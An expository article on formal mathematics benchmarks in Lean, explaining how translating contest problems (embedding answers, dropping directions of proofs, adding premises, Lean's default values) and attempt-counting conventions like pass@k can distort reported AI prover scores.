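# Answers given away in formal mathematics benchmarks, and how they distort reported AI results

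## What does a machine-checked score on a mathematics benchmark measure?

A formal mathematics benchmark is a collection of problems written in a language precise enough for a computer to check proofs of them. The score of an AI system, called a prover, is the percentage of problems for which it produces a proof that the computer accepts. Nobody has to check the proofs by hand, which is slow for long proofs and which referees sometimes cannot finish. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. After four years, the referees would say only that they were "99% certain" the proof was right, and removing the doubt took a further decade of formal verification.

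When a computer accepts a proof, the proof is correct, but the theorem it proves may not be the same as the problem on the contest paper. Contest problems are written in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into a formal language first.

The software for this work is a proof assistant, in which a person or an AI writes definitions, theorems and proofs as code. AI researchers use Lean most; Isabelle, Coq and Metamath are alternatives. Inside Lean, a small component called the kernel decides whether a proof is valid. According to the online guide *What is the kernel?*, the kernel is small because only its check counts. The tools that search for a proof can be complicated and full of bugs, since they must all produce a complete proof in the kernel's minimal language for it to check. A language model can therefore guess freely, because a wrong guess fails the check. Lean now ships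 with several kernels, some from independent developers, so a second program can recheck what the first accepted.

According to the Lean reference manual, when Lean accepts a proof, this guarantees only that the proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. According to the manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but "not whether it is the intended statement".

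### How a formal statement is built

The following theorem comes from *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021), an early benchmark. It appears here as a prover would receive it.

```
theorem algebra_sqineq_2unitcircatblt1
  (a b : ℝ)
  (h₀ : a^2 + b^2 = 2) :
  a * b ≤ 1 :=
sorry
```

The first line names the theorem, and the name has no mathematical content. The second introduces the variables *a* and *b*, which are real numbers. The third gives a hypothesis, which the proof may assume, and labels it `h₀` so that the proof can refer to it. The goal comes after the colon at the end of that line and is to show that *ab* is at most 1. The proof belongs after `:=`, where the keyword `sorry` marks a gap that the prover must fill. Lean will process a file with such gaps, but it treats each one as an unproved axiom, and a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on reveals any that remain.

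GPT-f, an early prover from OpenAI, filled the gap with one line:

```
nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

Here `nlinarith` is a tactic, a routine that builds part of a proof automatically, in this case for inequalities that involve products. The brackets contain three facts as hints: the squares of *a*, of *b* and of *a* − *b* are never negative. The result follows from the third, since (*a* − *b*)² ≥ 0 implies 2*ab* ≤ *a*² + *b*² = 2, and so *ab* ≤ 1. Zheng and colleagues point out that the tactic fails on this goal without such hints, so the model's contribution was to find them.

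A single symbol can change the problem. If a translator wrote ℕ, the natural numbers, where the theorem has ℝ, the hypothesis would hold only when *a* = *b* = 1. The goal would then become 1 ≤ 1, and the kernel would accept a proof of that too.

### From the contest paper to the percentage

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) divides the process of getting from a problem to a published score into five steps. A question from the AMC 12, an American school contest, illustrates each step.

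1. The problem exists in English. Problem 11 of the 2000 paper gives two non-zero real numbers with *ab* = *a* − *b*, and asks which of five listed numbers is a possible value of *a*/*b* + *b*/*a* − *ab*.
2. A translator writes the formal statement. The two numbers become variables, the two conditions become hypotheses, and the goal becomes *a*/*b* + *b*/*a* − *ab* = 2. In miniF2F this work took a practised person about 15 minutes per problem.
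3. The prover receives the statement and returns a proof. One that works clears the fractions, substitutes the second hypothesis and leaves the remaining algebra to a tactic.
4. The kernel accepts or rejects the proof.
5. A script counts the acceptances and divides by the number of problems.

Only the kernel's check, at step 4, gives mathematical certainty. It shows that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the contest problem made sense, the translation was faithful or the script counted correctly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues find that most defects arise in the translation.

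Stricter checking does not rule out errors in the formal statements themselves. The Lean project's public leaderboard verifies every submission with comparator, a tool from Lean's developers. Comparator takes a trusted file containing the statements with their placeholders, confirms that the submitted theorems match them exactly, and runs the proofs through the kernels. According to the manual, this process still assumes that the trusted file contains no human error. Flaws in the checking software can also produce false scores. A Lean bug, since fixed, allowed at least three proofs from one prover to count without ordinary kernel verification.

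### Answers in the statement, and five test sets

The goal in the translated AMC problem contains 2, the answer that contestants had to pick out. An answer problem is one that asks the solver to find something and prove it right. Its translation is in answer-given form if the statement already contains the answer, and in answer-withheld form if the prover must supply both the answer and the proof, usually by filling a second placeholder. Translators include the answer because "find all *n*" is not a claim, so the kernel would have no theorem to check.

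Most published scores on this subject come from five test sets.

- miniF2F has 488 problems from school contests, the International Mathematical Olympiad and coursework, half of them for validation and half for testing. Its answer problems are in answer-given form.
- FIMO has 149 algebra and number theory problems from Olympiad shortlists. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *FIMO*, appended the answers to the answer problems, had GPT-4 translate the lot and checked the results by hand.
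- ProofNet, from Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *ProofNet*, has 371 theorems, mostly from undergraduate textbooks, and serves to test automatic translation as well as proving.
- PutnamBench draws on the Putnam, a North American university contest. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, began with 640 problems, and the project's page, University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench*, now counts 672 in Lean. About 60% of Putnam problems are answer problems, and the benchmark supports both forms.
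- CombiBench has 100 combinatorics problems, from school exercises to the Olympiad, 45% of them answer problems. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CombiBench*, also support both forms. Almost every Olympiad problem took them more than three hours to translate, and some took more than eight.

Provers can now solve most of the problems in the older benchmarks. Kung and colleagues describe miniF2F and PutnamBench as saturated, and the prover described in Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) had solved all 672 PutnamBench problems by August 2026. When Tsoukalas and colleagues released PutnamBench two years earlier, the systems they tested in Lean together solved one problem.

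### How many attempts a score allows

A language model gives a different proof each time it runs, so a score depends on how often the model may try. Pass@k is the share of problems solved when a prover has *k* attempts at each, with one accepted proof enough. The measure came from research on code generation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an unbiased way to estimate it for a single problem: make *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* that succeed, and compute

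$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* are all failures. Averaging over the problems gives the reported figure.

A prover that rarely succeeds can still get a respectable pass@*k* score if *k* is large. With a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a prover has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 independent attempts. When Kung and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 128 times on each of 30 Olympiad-style problems in Lean, 4.6% of the attempts succeeded, but the pass@128 score was 20%, or six problems. On 30 harder problems, 0.2% of the attempts succeeded and the pass@128 score was 3.3%, or one problem.

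Extra attempts do not always raise a score much. GPT-f's score on miniF2F rose from 24.6% with one attempt to 29.2% with eight. If it had had a 24.6% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, eight attempts would have solved about 90% of them. The small rise implies that the set consisted mostly of problems GPT-f solved nearly every time and problems it almost never solved.

Running a prover thousands of times and keeping the proofs that pass is a legitimate way to prove theorems, though it takes a lot of computation, because the kernel rejects every failed attempt. But scores can mislead when readers compare them across different values of *k*, the number of attempts allowed per problem. In March 2025, Tsoukalas (2024) reported in *PutnamBench*, a chat thread started the previous year, that the leader had solved 8 of 657 problems at pass@4096. Four general-purpose models, including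 OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had solved none at pass@1. These figures don't show whether the leader was a better prover or just had more attempts.

Other conditions behind a score can also be easy to miss. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) lists a best score of 12/100 on CombiBench, measured at pass@16 with the answers given. The prover attempted only 77 of the 100 problems, because the evaluation left out those that did not work with its version of Lean and those with several placeholders. It solved nearly 16% of the problems it attempted.

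Since then, *k* has become hard to define. Current provers are mostly agents that call Lean while they work, read its error messages and revise. In *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos ?*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Xue (2026) asked what pass@k can mean when a prover never has to submit a proof that Lean rejects. Jason Rute, who works on AI theorem proving, replied that conventions have split. Some researchers count only independent runs of the whole agent, while others multiply by the number of model calls inside each run, so the reported values can differ wildly for two systems with similar methods and budgets. Logical Intelligence launched Aleph once per problem in each run, which gives a small *k* if only launches count, but Aleph called Lean's checker 2,538 times on an average problem and 37,061 times on the most demanding one. The company also relaunched the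 unsolved problems with larger budgets. Aleph's average cost of about 74 dollars per solved problem is a better guide to the effort than any *k* would be.

### Three tasks behind similar headlines

A prover that starts from a finished formal statement only has to prove it. A system that starts from the English problem and must end with a Lean proof has a larger task, because a person or a program must also write the formal statement. A third task is to write a solution in ordinary language, which the kernel does not check.

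Two of these setups produced the same score on the 2025 Putnam contest. Kung and colleagues gave the twelve problems as Lean statements to LEAP, an agent built around Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it proved them all. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the company received the problems from an official proctor as each part of the exam began, and its prover also produced twelve Lean proofs, eight of them within the exam time. The kernel provides the same guarantee in both cases. But Axiom's proofs solve the contest problems only if the Lean statements match them, and LEAP's result does not test translation at all. Aleph falls somewhere in between, since it had the English text beside the Lean statement and could detect when the two disagreed.

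Headlines about AI results at mathematics olympiads usually concern solutions written in ordinary language. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with written solutions marked by human graders. In July 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported the first perfect score by an AI model. Neither score predicts how well the same model would do in Lean.

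A model can score much lower when it must write Lean than when it writes proofs in ordinary language, even on identical problems. Human experts gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary-language proofs, with one attempt per problem, 55.2% of the available points on the easier Olympiad-style set and 17.6% on the harder one. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 128 attempts, proved only 20% and 3.3% of the problems in Lean. These measures are not quite equivalent, because only human markers can give partial credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Lean scores did not change when it was given a correct English proof to translate. Kung and colleagues conclude that writing valid Lean was more of an obstacle than the mathematics. Results from their own agent, LEAP, support this conclusion, since it reached 83.3% and 56.7% using the same model. A low formal score may therefore be weak evidence about whether a model can solve the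 problem.

In 2021 the formal score was the higher one. GPT-3, answering in ordinary language, had scored 6.0% on the algebra problems in a benchmark called MATH, while GPT-f, a smaller model, proved 51.4% of a sample of them in Lean. The Lean statements given to GPT-f already contained the answers, which GPT-3 had to produce itself. Zheng and colleagues offered the comparison as a rough measure of what a formal system adds, and some of the gain surely came from Lean's automation, since a simple search with no neural network reached 31.4%.

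## How does the answer get into the theorem, and how much work does that save?

A theorem has to be true or false, and "find all positive integers *n* such that *n* + 1 divides *n*² + 1" is neither. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) treats such a problem as a predicate, a template that becomes a proposition when filled in with an answer. With the answer {1}, it becomes "1 is the only positive integer with this property", which is true. With {1, 2}, it becomes a false proposition, because 3 does not divide 5.

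The easiest way to turn a "find" problem into a theorem is to look up the answer and ask for a proof that it is correct, so "find all *n*" becomes "show that *n* is 1". If a translator asks instead for a proof that some answer exists, a prover might succeed without finding it, because in Lean's logic one can prove that an object exists without specifying it.

### How the habit spread

Zheng and colleagues chose this rewording for miniF2F in 2021. They judged "find all" problems "not directly formalizable", so they wrote the answer into the statement and, where needed, added a claim that no other answer exists. They conceded that the result is "at times, a much easier exercise" and expected this to complicate comparisons between provers and human contestants. For multiple-choice questions, they stated the right option and dropped the others.

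A year later the rewording became a routine step in automatic translation. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had language models translate contest problems into Isabelle. Before each translation, they added "The final answer is" and the answer to the end of the question. They checked 150 translations by hand and found only 38 perfect. Training on machine-translated problems still raised a prover's score on miniF2F from 29.6% to 35.2%, which gave other researchers a reason to produce such statements in bulk.

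Liu and colleagues used the same method for FIMO. One of their problems asks for all pairs (*k*, *n*) of positive integers for which 7<sup>*k*</sup> − 3<sup>*n*</sup> divides *k*⁴ + *n*², and the reworded version ends with the answer, (2, 4). Later training sets were far too large to translate by hand. For *Lean Workbook*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected about 57,000 translated problems from an online contest forum, using one language model to extract the questions and answers and another to translate them. They explained that "Lean 4 only supports proof questions", so they added "Show that it is" and the answer to the problems used to train their translation model. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) started from 869,659 problems in ordinary language. NuminaMath-LEAN, described in *Ax-Prover* (2025), has about 104,000 formal problems, and a translation model wrote 80.7% of the statements.

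Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Discover and Prove* that every automatic translation method they know of embeds the answer. But in *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate 75 contest problems and left the answers out. Embedding the answer is a convention that Lean does not require, since a Lean file can leave one gap for the answer and another for the proof.

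Checks on translation quality are unlikely to catch the leak, because they often compare the formal statement with the reworded problem, not the original. The judging instructions in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) include a word problem about apples that ends "Show that it is 7". A judge who follows them marks the translation as consistent if its conclusion gives that answer, and would mark it down for omitting it.

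### One problem in both forms

Here is the divisibility problem with the answer given. The braces on the left describe the set of positive integers with the required property, and the goal is to prove that this set contains 1 and nothing else.

```
theorem divides_given :
  {n : ℕ | 0 < n ∧ n + 1 ∣ n^2 + 1} = {1} :=
sorry
```

In answer-withheld form, the placeholder for the answer sits in a separate definition.

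```
abbrev solution : Set ℕ := sorry

theorem divides_withheld :
  {n : ℕ | 0 < n ∧ n + 1 ∣ n^2 + 1} = solution :=
sorry
```

The proof rests on one identity:

$$n^2 + 1 = (n+1)(n-1) + 2$$

If *n* + 1 divides the left side, it must also divide the 2 that remains on the right. Since *n* is at least 1, *n* + 1 is at least 2, and the only divisor of 2 that large is 2. So *n* = 1, and this value works because 2 divides 2.

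| Task | Who does it when the answer is given | Who does it when the answer is withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Find the candidate, *n* = 1 | Translator | Prover |
| Write it as a set in Lean | Translator | Prover |
| Show that 1 has the property | Prover | Prover |
| Show that no other positive integer has it | Prover | Prover |

Nearly all the mathematics is in the last row, which is the same in both forms. A prover that starts from the identity gets the answer as a by-product of the proof. One that starts by experimenting needs only a few trials, since *n* = 1 works and 2, 3, 4 and 5 each leave a remainder of 2. That constant remainder also strongly hints at the identity, so a prover that skips the search because it has the answer may miss the hint. Tsoukalas and colleagues make a similar point about Putnam problems, where finding the answer may overlap heavily with proving it.

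The given answer does remove one risk. A prover that wrongly settled on {1, 2} would spend all its attempts on a false theorem.

### What the answer saves

For many school problems, being given the answer saves almost no work, because a computer can find it at once. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the girls at a school line up in rows of eight with seven left over, and the question is how many would be left over in rows of four. The formal version assumes that *n* leaves remainder 7 on division by 8 and asks for a proof that it leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. Lean's `omega` tactic, which handles this kind of whole-number arithmetic, proves it without help. A prover without the answer would only have to find the remainder when 7 is divided by 4 first.

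Some problems that look harder can also be solved by computation. Sun and colleagues use a 2026 question from the AIME, an American school contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In an isosceles triangle *ABC* with *AB* = *BC*, *I* is the centre of the inscribed circle. The sides of triangles *ABC* and *AIC* are all whole numbers, and their perimeters are in the ratio 125 to 6. The question asks for the smallest possible *AB*. The answer is 245, with *AC* = 10 and *AI* = 7. A prover that has this number must still confirm that it works and rule out the 244 smaller values. A program that tries each length in turn does both, and it finds 245 without being given it.

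In other problems the answer is easy to guess and hard to prove. Problem B5 of the 2008 Putnam, which Tsoukalas and colleagues use to illustrate their format, asks for all continuously differentiable functions *f* on the real numbers such that, for every rational number *q*, *f*(*q*) is rational and has the same denominator as *q*. Anyone who tries straight lines will soon arrive at *f*(*x*) = *x* + *n* and *f*(*x*) = −*x* + *n*, where *n* is any integer. These are all the solutions, but showing that takes an argument:

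1. Take a rational *x* and a whole number *m* that is a multiple of its denominator. The denominators of *x* and *x* + 1/*m* both divide *m*, so *m* times the difference *f*(*x* + 1/*m*) − *f*(*x*) is an integer.
2. As *m* grows, these integers approach the slope of *f* at *x*. The slope at every rational point is therefore an integer.
3. The slope varies continuously, so it cannot jump from one integer to another. It is constant, and *f* is a straight line *cx* + *d*.
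4. The number *d* is *f*(0), an integer. If *c* were 0, *f*(1/2) would be an integer too, and if *c* were 2 or more in size, *f*(1/*c*) would be. Both break the rule on denominators, so *c* is 1 or −1.

Stating the answer in the theorem removes the need to guess it but still leaves all four steps. Similarly, in the FIMO problem above, a search through small numbers quickly finds (2, 4), where −32 divides 32, but cannot rule out larger pairs. Solutions to problems about unknown functions are not always so obvious, however, and Liu, Yin and colleagues found these problems particularly hard for the language model they asked to find FIMO's answers.

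The answer is worth most when finding it is hard and checking it is routine. Suppose that *a* and *b* are non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the task is to find the largest possible value of *a*²*b*. A solver must set up the maximisation and carry it out, for instance with calculus, to get 4/27. If the statement already contains 4/27, the calculus is unnecessary. Substituting *a* = 1 − *b* turns the inequality into a claim about one polynomial, which factors:

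$$\frac{4}{27} - b(1-b)^2 = \left(b - \frac{1}{3}\right)^2\left(\frac{4}{3} - b\right)$$

Neither factor on the right can be negative when *b* is between 0 and 1, which proves the bound, and *b* = 1/3 attains it. A student would find the maximisation easy too, but some research problems also divide into finding an answer and verifying it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems in Lean, allows for questions where "discovering the answer is the primary challenge and verification is routine".

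Contest problems can also be hard both to answer and to prove. The last problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest non-overlapping rectangular tiles that leave exactly one uncovered square in every row and every column of a 2025 × 2025 grid. The answer is 2,112, although the obvious plan, leaving a diagonal uncovered, takes 4,048. A prover given the answer must still construct the tiling and show that no smaller one exists, but it will not waste effort trying to prove that 4,048 is the minimum. It also has a clue to the construction, because 2025 is 45² and 2,112 is 2025 + 2 × 45 − 3. Andy Jiang observed, in a reply to Myers (2025) in the thread *IMO 2025 problem statements* on the Lean community's chat server, that general-purpose language models sometimes got each of that year's problems right except this one.

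### Yes-or-no questions and multiple choice

Some problems have only a few possible answers. If a problem asks whether an object exists, the formal statement has to assert either that it does or that it does not, which gives away the answer. In information theory, identifying one of *k* equally likely options takes log₂ *k* bits, so revealing a yes-or-no answer leaks 1 bit, and revealing the right choice among five leaks about 2.3.

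When the leak is this small, a prover without the answer can try every possibility. It can attempt both a statement and its negation, which takes at most twice as much work as attempting only the true one. For multiple choice, Zheng and colleagues suggested a fair version of miniF2F in which provers run on all five options and score only by proving the right one. That takes about five times as much work. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a corrected edition of the benchmark that instead rewrites at least one question so that the formal statement keeps all the options.

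The work needed to try every candidate is also falling. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a prover to handle all the candidates in a single run instead of starting afresh for each. On 630 school-contest problems, it matched the accuracy of the one-at-a-time method while generating about a sixth as much text.

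Bits are a poor measure of difficulty, though, because they depend on how many candidates an answer rules out, not on the work needed to rule them out. If the answer to the tiling problem could be any whole number up to 4,048, revealing that it is 2,112 would provide about 12 bits. Revealing the same number as the answer to 48 × 44, with the same range of possible answers, would also provide about 12 bits but save only a few seconds. The answer to the divisibility problem could in principle be any of infinitely many sets of positive integers, so no fixed number of bits is enough to specify every candidate, yet five trial divisions are enough to guess the answer.

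### How many problems ask for an answer

Liu, Yin and colleagues counted the answer problems in four of the test sets. They also asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to find the answers in ordinary language, checking and revising its work up to 30 times.

| Test set | Problems | Answer problems | Share | Answers the model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 660 | 340 | 52% | 293 (86%) |
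| CombiBench | 100 | 45 | 45% | 32 (71%) |
| FIMO | 149 | 70 | 47% | 43 (61%) |
| miniF2F, test half | 244 | 194 or 197 | 80% or 81% | All |

Their paper gives both figures for miniF2F, in different places. In all, more than half of the 1,153 problems require finding an answer. ProofNet has none of these, because all its exercises are proof problems.

Other counts agree reasonably well. Sun and colleagues found 346 answer problems among the 672 in the later version of PutnamBench, again just over half. The 60% estimate from Tsoukalas and colleagues is for Putnam problems in general, not the ones in the benchmark. Liu, Zheng and colleagues rewrote 375 of miniF2F's 488 problems, or 77%, as questions with an answer to find. Myers noted that all five non-geometry problems at the 2025 Olympiad asked contestants to determine something.

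The share of answer problems is a poor guide to how much a benchmark gives away. miniF2F has by far the highest share, but the model found every answer, so including them probably saves a modern system very little work. FIMO has a lower share, but the model failed to find 27 of the 70 answers, which the formal statements supply. These success rates may overstate how well the model would do on new problems. The contest questions and their solutions have been public for years, and Liu, Yin and colleagues could not rule out that the model had seen them in training. Lucky guesses also counted, because the model only had to give the right answer.

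### Is it fair to give the answer?

There is a reasonable case for including the answer in the theorem. A benchmark for provers is supposed to test proving, and a score that also depends on finding answers mixes two abilities. In the *Discover and Prove* experiments, the language model found more than 80% of PutnamBench's answers, while the formal provers in the comparison proved fewer than 10% of its problems. If finding the answer is the easy part, leaving it out adds little to the test. A developer who pairs a prover with a language model that supplies the answers will also want to know how good the prover is on its own.

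The other advantage of including the right answer in the theorem is that the kernel alone can check whether the prover has succeeded. If the prover has to supply the answer, someone must also check that it is a real one, because the kernel will accept an answer that only restates the question.

Critics of giving the answer away object mainly to what people conclude from the scores. Tsoukalas and colleagues argue that rewording a problem to include its answer makes it easier, because producing the answer "can constitute the majority of the difficulty". Jason Rute remarked in the Olympiad thread that some people object to calling the answer-withheld form "hard mode" and call it "standard mode", because human contestants have to produce the answer themselves. In tests by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, early provers solved about half as many school-level problems without the answers as with them.

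The argument that finding answers is the easy part is also less convincing now, because it relied on provers being weak, and Logical Intelligence's Aleph has since proved every problem in PutnamBench. The tiling problem also shows that a new contest can include a problem whose answer language models do not find.

Giving a prover the answer is therefore defensible as a test of proving, but the resulting score should not be compared with that of a person or model that had to find the answers. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* makes such a comparison. The prover was given the correct answers to 15 AIME problems and proved 6 of them, and the same table marks the problems that DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, had solved by finding the answers. The comparison cannot show which model is better at AIME problems, because only the prover was given the answers and only the prover had to prove them.

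PutnamBench supports both forms, but developers almost always report results with the answers included. In a 2026 version of their paper, Sun and colleagues counted 33 such evaluations on the benchmark's Lean leaderboard and only 2 in which the system had to find the answers itself.

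## What else can a translation give away, and what work can it add?

A translator can change the difficulty of a problem without including the answer. Compared with the original problem, the theorem becomes easier to prove if the translator strengthens the hypotheses or weakens the goal, and harder, sometimes impossible, if the translator weakens the hypotheses or strengthens the goal.

### One direction of an "if and only if"

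Problem 2 of the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all real numbers *x* such that

$$\sqrt{3-x} - \sqrt{x+1} > \frac{1}{2}$$

The solutions run from −1 up to, but not including, 1 − √31/8, which is about 0.3. A contestant has to show that every solution lies in this interval, and also that every number in the interval is a solution. In miniF2F the problem is called `imo_1962_p2`. In current Lean notation it reads:

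```
theorem imo_1962_p2
  (x : ℝ)
  (h₀ : 0 ≤ 3 - x)
  (h₁ : 0 ≤ x + 1)
  (h₂ : 1 / 2 < Real.sqrt (3 - x) - Real.sqrt (x + 1)) :
  -1 ≤ x ∧ x < 1 - Real.sqrt 31 / 8 :=
sorry
```

The inequality is now a hypothesis, `h₂`, and the goal is to show that *x* lies in the interval. A prover has to rule out the numbers outside the interval, but it doesn't have to show that those inside are solutions. Liu, Yin and colleagues use this theorem to illustrate how an "if and only if" can become a one-way implication.

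A one-way theorem does not determine the answer. If the goal were only to prove that *x* lies between −1 and 3, the theorem would still be true and would follow at once from `h₀` and `h₁`. The missing direction has a short proof here, because the left side of the inequality decreases as *x* grows and equals 1/2 at the upper end of the interval. It is therefore above 1/2 everywhere before that. Liu, Yin and colleagues restored this direction by writing the answer as a set that must contain exactly the solutions.

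The hypothesis `h₁` is necessary in Lean, although it looks like a second giveaway because it amounts to −1 ≤ *x*, which is half of the goal. Lean's library defines the square root of every negative number as 0, so without `h₁` the number −2 would satisfy the inequality (√5 − 0 is more than 1/2) and the theorem would be false.

### A bound without the minimum

Problems about largest and smallest values can lose a direction too. Liu, Zheng and colleagues give the example of finding the minimum of *x*² − 2*x* + 1, which is 0. A translator may turn it into this:

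```
theorem lower_bound (x : ℝ) : 0 ≤ x^2 - 2*x + 1 := sorry
```

The proof is one line, because the expression equals (*x* − 1)² and a square is never negative. But the expression is never below −5 either, and −5 is not its minimum. To be the minimum, 0 must also be a value that the expression takes:

```
theorem minimum :
  (∀ x : ℝ, 0 ≤ x^2 - 2*x + 1) ∧
  (∃ x : ℝ, x^2 - 2*x + 1 = 0) := sorry
```

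The second half requires the prover to produce *x* = 1. That is trivial here, but in the 2025 Olympiad's tiling problem, omitting the second half would remove the need to construct a tiling with 2,112 tiles and leave only the proof that fewer tiles are not enough.

Liu, Yin and colleagues found this fault more often than any other when they rechecked FIMO and the test half of miniF2F. Their four most common kinds of mismatch covered 27 problems. In 16 of these, the formal statement left out whether the extreme value could be reached. Another four had incomplete goals, and three had extra conditions.

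### Dropped parts and extra premises

In Problem 6 of the 1983 Olympiad, contestants had to prove that *a*²*b*(*a* − *b*) + *b*²*c*(*b* − *c*) + *c*²*a*(*c* − *a*) is never negative when *a*, *b* and *c* are the side lengths of a triangle, and to determine when it is zero. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the miniF2F statement contains only the inequality. An edition of miniF2F from Harmonic, a company that builds AI provers, adds that the expression is zero exactly when *a* = *b* = *c*. This restores the missing part of the proof, but it also gives the prover a condition that contestants had to find themselves.

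Another miniF2F statement stops one step early. The last problem of the 1981 Olympiad defines a function *f* by three rules and asks for *f*(4, 1981). The value is a tower of 1,984 twos, minus 3, far too large to write out in digits. The formal goal is instead the rule that leads from each value to the next:

$$f(4, y+1) = 2^{f(4,y)+3} - 3$$

That rule is most of the solution. A contestant would still have to start from *f*(4, 0) = 13, notice that applying the rule repeatedly builds the tower, and count its levels.

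A dropped step can also change the answer. In one question that Liu, Zheng and colleagues translated, the solver has to add up the proper divisors of 284 (all its divisors except 284 itself), and then add up the proper divisors of the result. Their Lean version stops after the first sum, and they record the answer as 220. The proper divisors of 220 add up to 284, so the correct answer to the English question is 284. A system that gave that answer would have it rejected.

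The crudest extra premise is the goal itself. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a translation model called Kimina-Autoformalizer. The exercise defines *S*<sub>*n*</sub> as the sum of the first *n* terms of a sequence *a*<sub>*n*</sub>, supposes that 2*S*<sub>*n*</sub>/*n* + *n* = 2*a*<sub>*n*</sub> + 1 for every *n*, and asks for a proof that the sequence is arithmetic, meaning that each term differs from the last by the same amount. The usual solution multiplies the equation by *n*, subtracts the corresponding equation for *n* − 1, and finds that each term is 1 more than the last. One translation by the model listed "the sequence is arithmetic" among the hypotheses, so a prover could finish by citing it.

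In a second attempt, the same model left out the premise that had made the theorem provable without any mathematics, but it summed the terms from *a*<sub>0</sub> to *a*<sub>*n*−1</sub> instead of from *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>*n*</sub>. The equation then forces the sequence to rise by 1/2 from *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>2</sub> and by 2/3 from *a*<sub>2</sub> to *a*<sub>3</sub>, so the goal is false and cannot be proved.

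Translators can also remove work by narrowing the range of a variable. The integer solutions of *x*² = 4*x* + 5 are 5 and −1. If a translator declares *x* to be a natural number, the theorem "*x* is 5" is true, and the prover doesn't have to find −1. Liu, Yin and colleagues found a subtler case, in which the statement fixed one of the unknowns, *c*, at 2, which was part of the answer. They made *c* a variable again and added conditions, for instance that no square greater than 1 divides it, so that the answer could be written in only one way.

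### When the translator does the modelling

In a word problem, much of the difficulty can lie in getting from the words to the equations. Liu, Zheng and colleagues illustrate their format with a physics question. A spherical droplet falls through still mist and absorbs all the water it meets, and its acceleration settles down to a constant value. The task is to find that value, which is one seventh of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. The formal version supplies three equations as hypotheses:

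$$mg = m\frac{dv}{dt} + v\frac{dm}{dt}, \qquad m = \frac{4}{3}\pi R^3 \rho, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = k\pi R^2 v$$

Here *m*, *v* and *R* are the droplet's mass, speed and radius, ρ is the density of water and *k* that of the mist. A physics student would have to see that the growing mass belongs in the equation of motion, and that the droplet sweeps up mist in proportion to its cross-section and speed. Once the equations are given, the value follows quickly. If the speed grows in proportion to time *t*, the last two equations make the radius grow as *t*² and the mass as *t*⁶. Momentum then grows as *t*⁷, so its rate of change is seven times the mass times the acceleration. Setting this equal to *mg* gives an acceleration of *g*/7. A full proof must also show that other possible motions approach this one, so some mathematics remains, but the solver no longer has to work out the physics.

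Geometry and counting problems can lose nearly all their difficulty in translation. Liu, Zheng and colleagues excluded both kinds when they translated problems from MATH500, a widely used set of 500 contest questions, because they judged that the difficulty "mainly lies in formalization". They observed that most of these problems become simple arithmetic once they are in formal language. Suppose a question asks how many committees of three a club of eight people can form. The solver has to see that order does not matter, so the count is 8 × 7 × 6 divided by 6. A translator who writes `Nat.choose 8 3 = 56` has already done that reasoning, and Lean can confirm the number by calculation.

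A translator can avoid this collapse by defining the objects to be counted and making their number the goal, which leaves the counting argument to the prover. But this can take hours for a single Olympiad problem, as CombiBench's translators found. Yu and colleagues note that existing benchmarks often leave out geometry, combinatorics and word problems because they are hard to formalise. Formal test sets may therefore contain too few problems whose main difficulty is modelling, even if every statement in them is faithful.

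### Lean's default values

Translation can also add work, or make a true claim false, because symbols in Lean do not always mean what they mean on paper. A Lean function has to return a value for every input of the right type. Where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined, Lean's library fills in a default. Dividing by zero gives zero:

```
example : (2 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (2 : ℝ) / 0 * 0 = 0 := by norm_num
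```

The natural numbers contain no negatives, so taking a larger one from a smaller one also gives zero:

```
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 + 3 = 3 := by norm_num
```

As the second line of each pair shows, dividing by a number and then multiplying by it, or subtracting a number and then adding it back, does not always return the original number. These conventions do not make Lean inconsistent, because its theorems about cancelling require a proof that the denominator is not zero or that the number subtracted is not larger than the number it is subtracted from. They cause trouble only when a translator copies a formula without checking these conditions.

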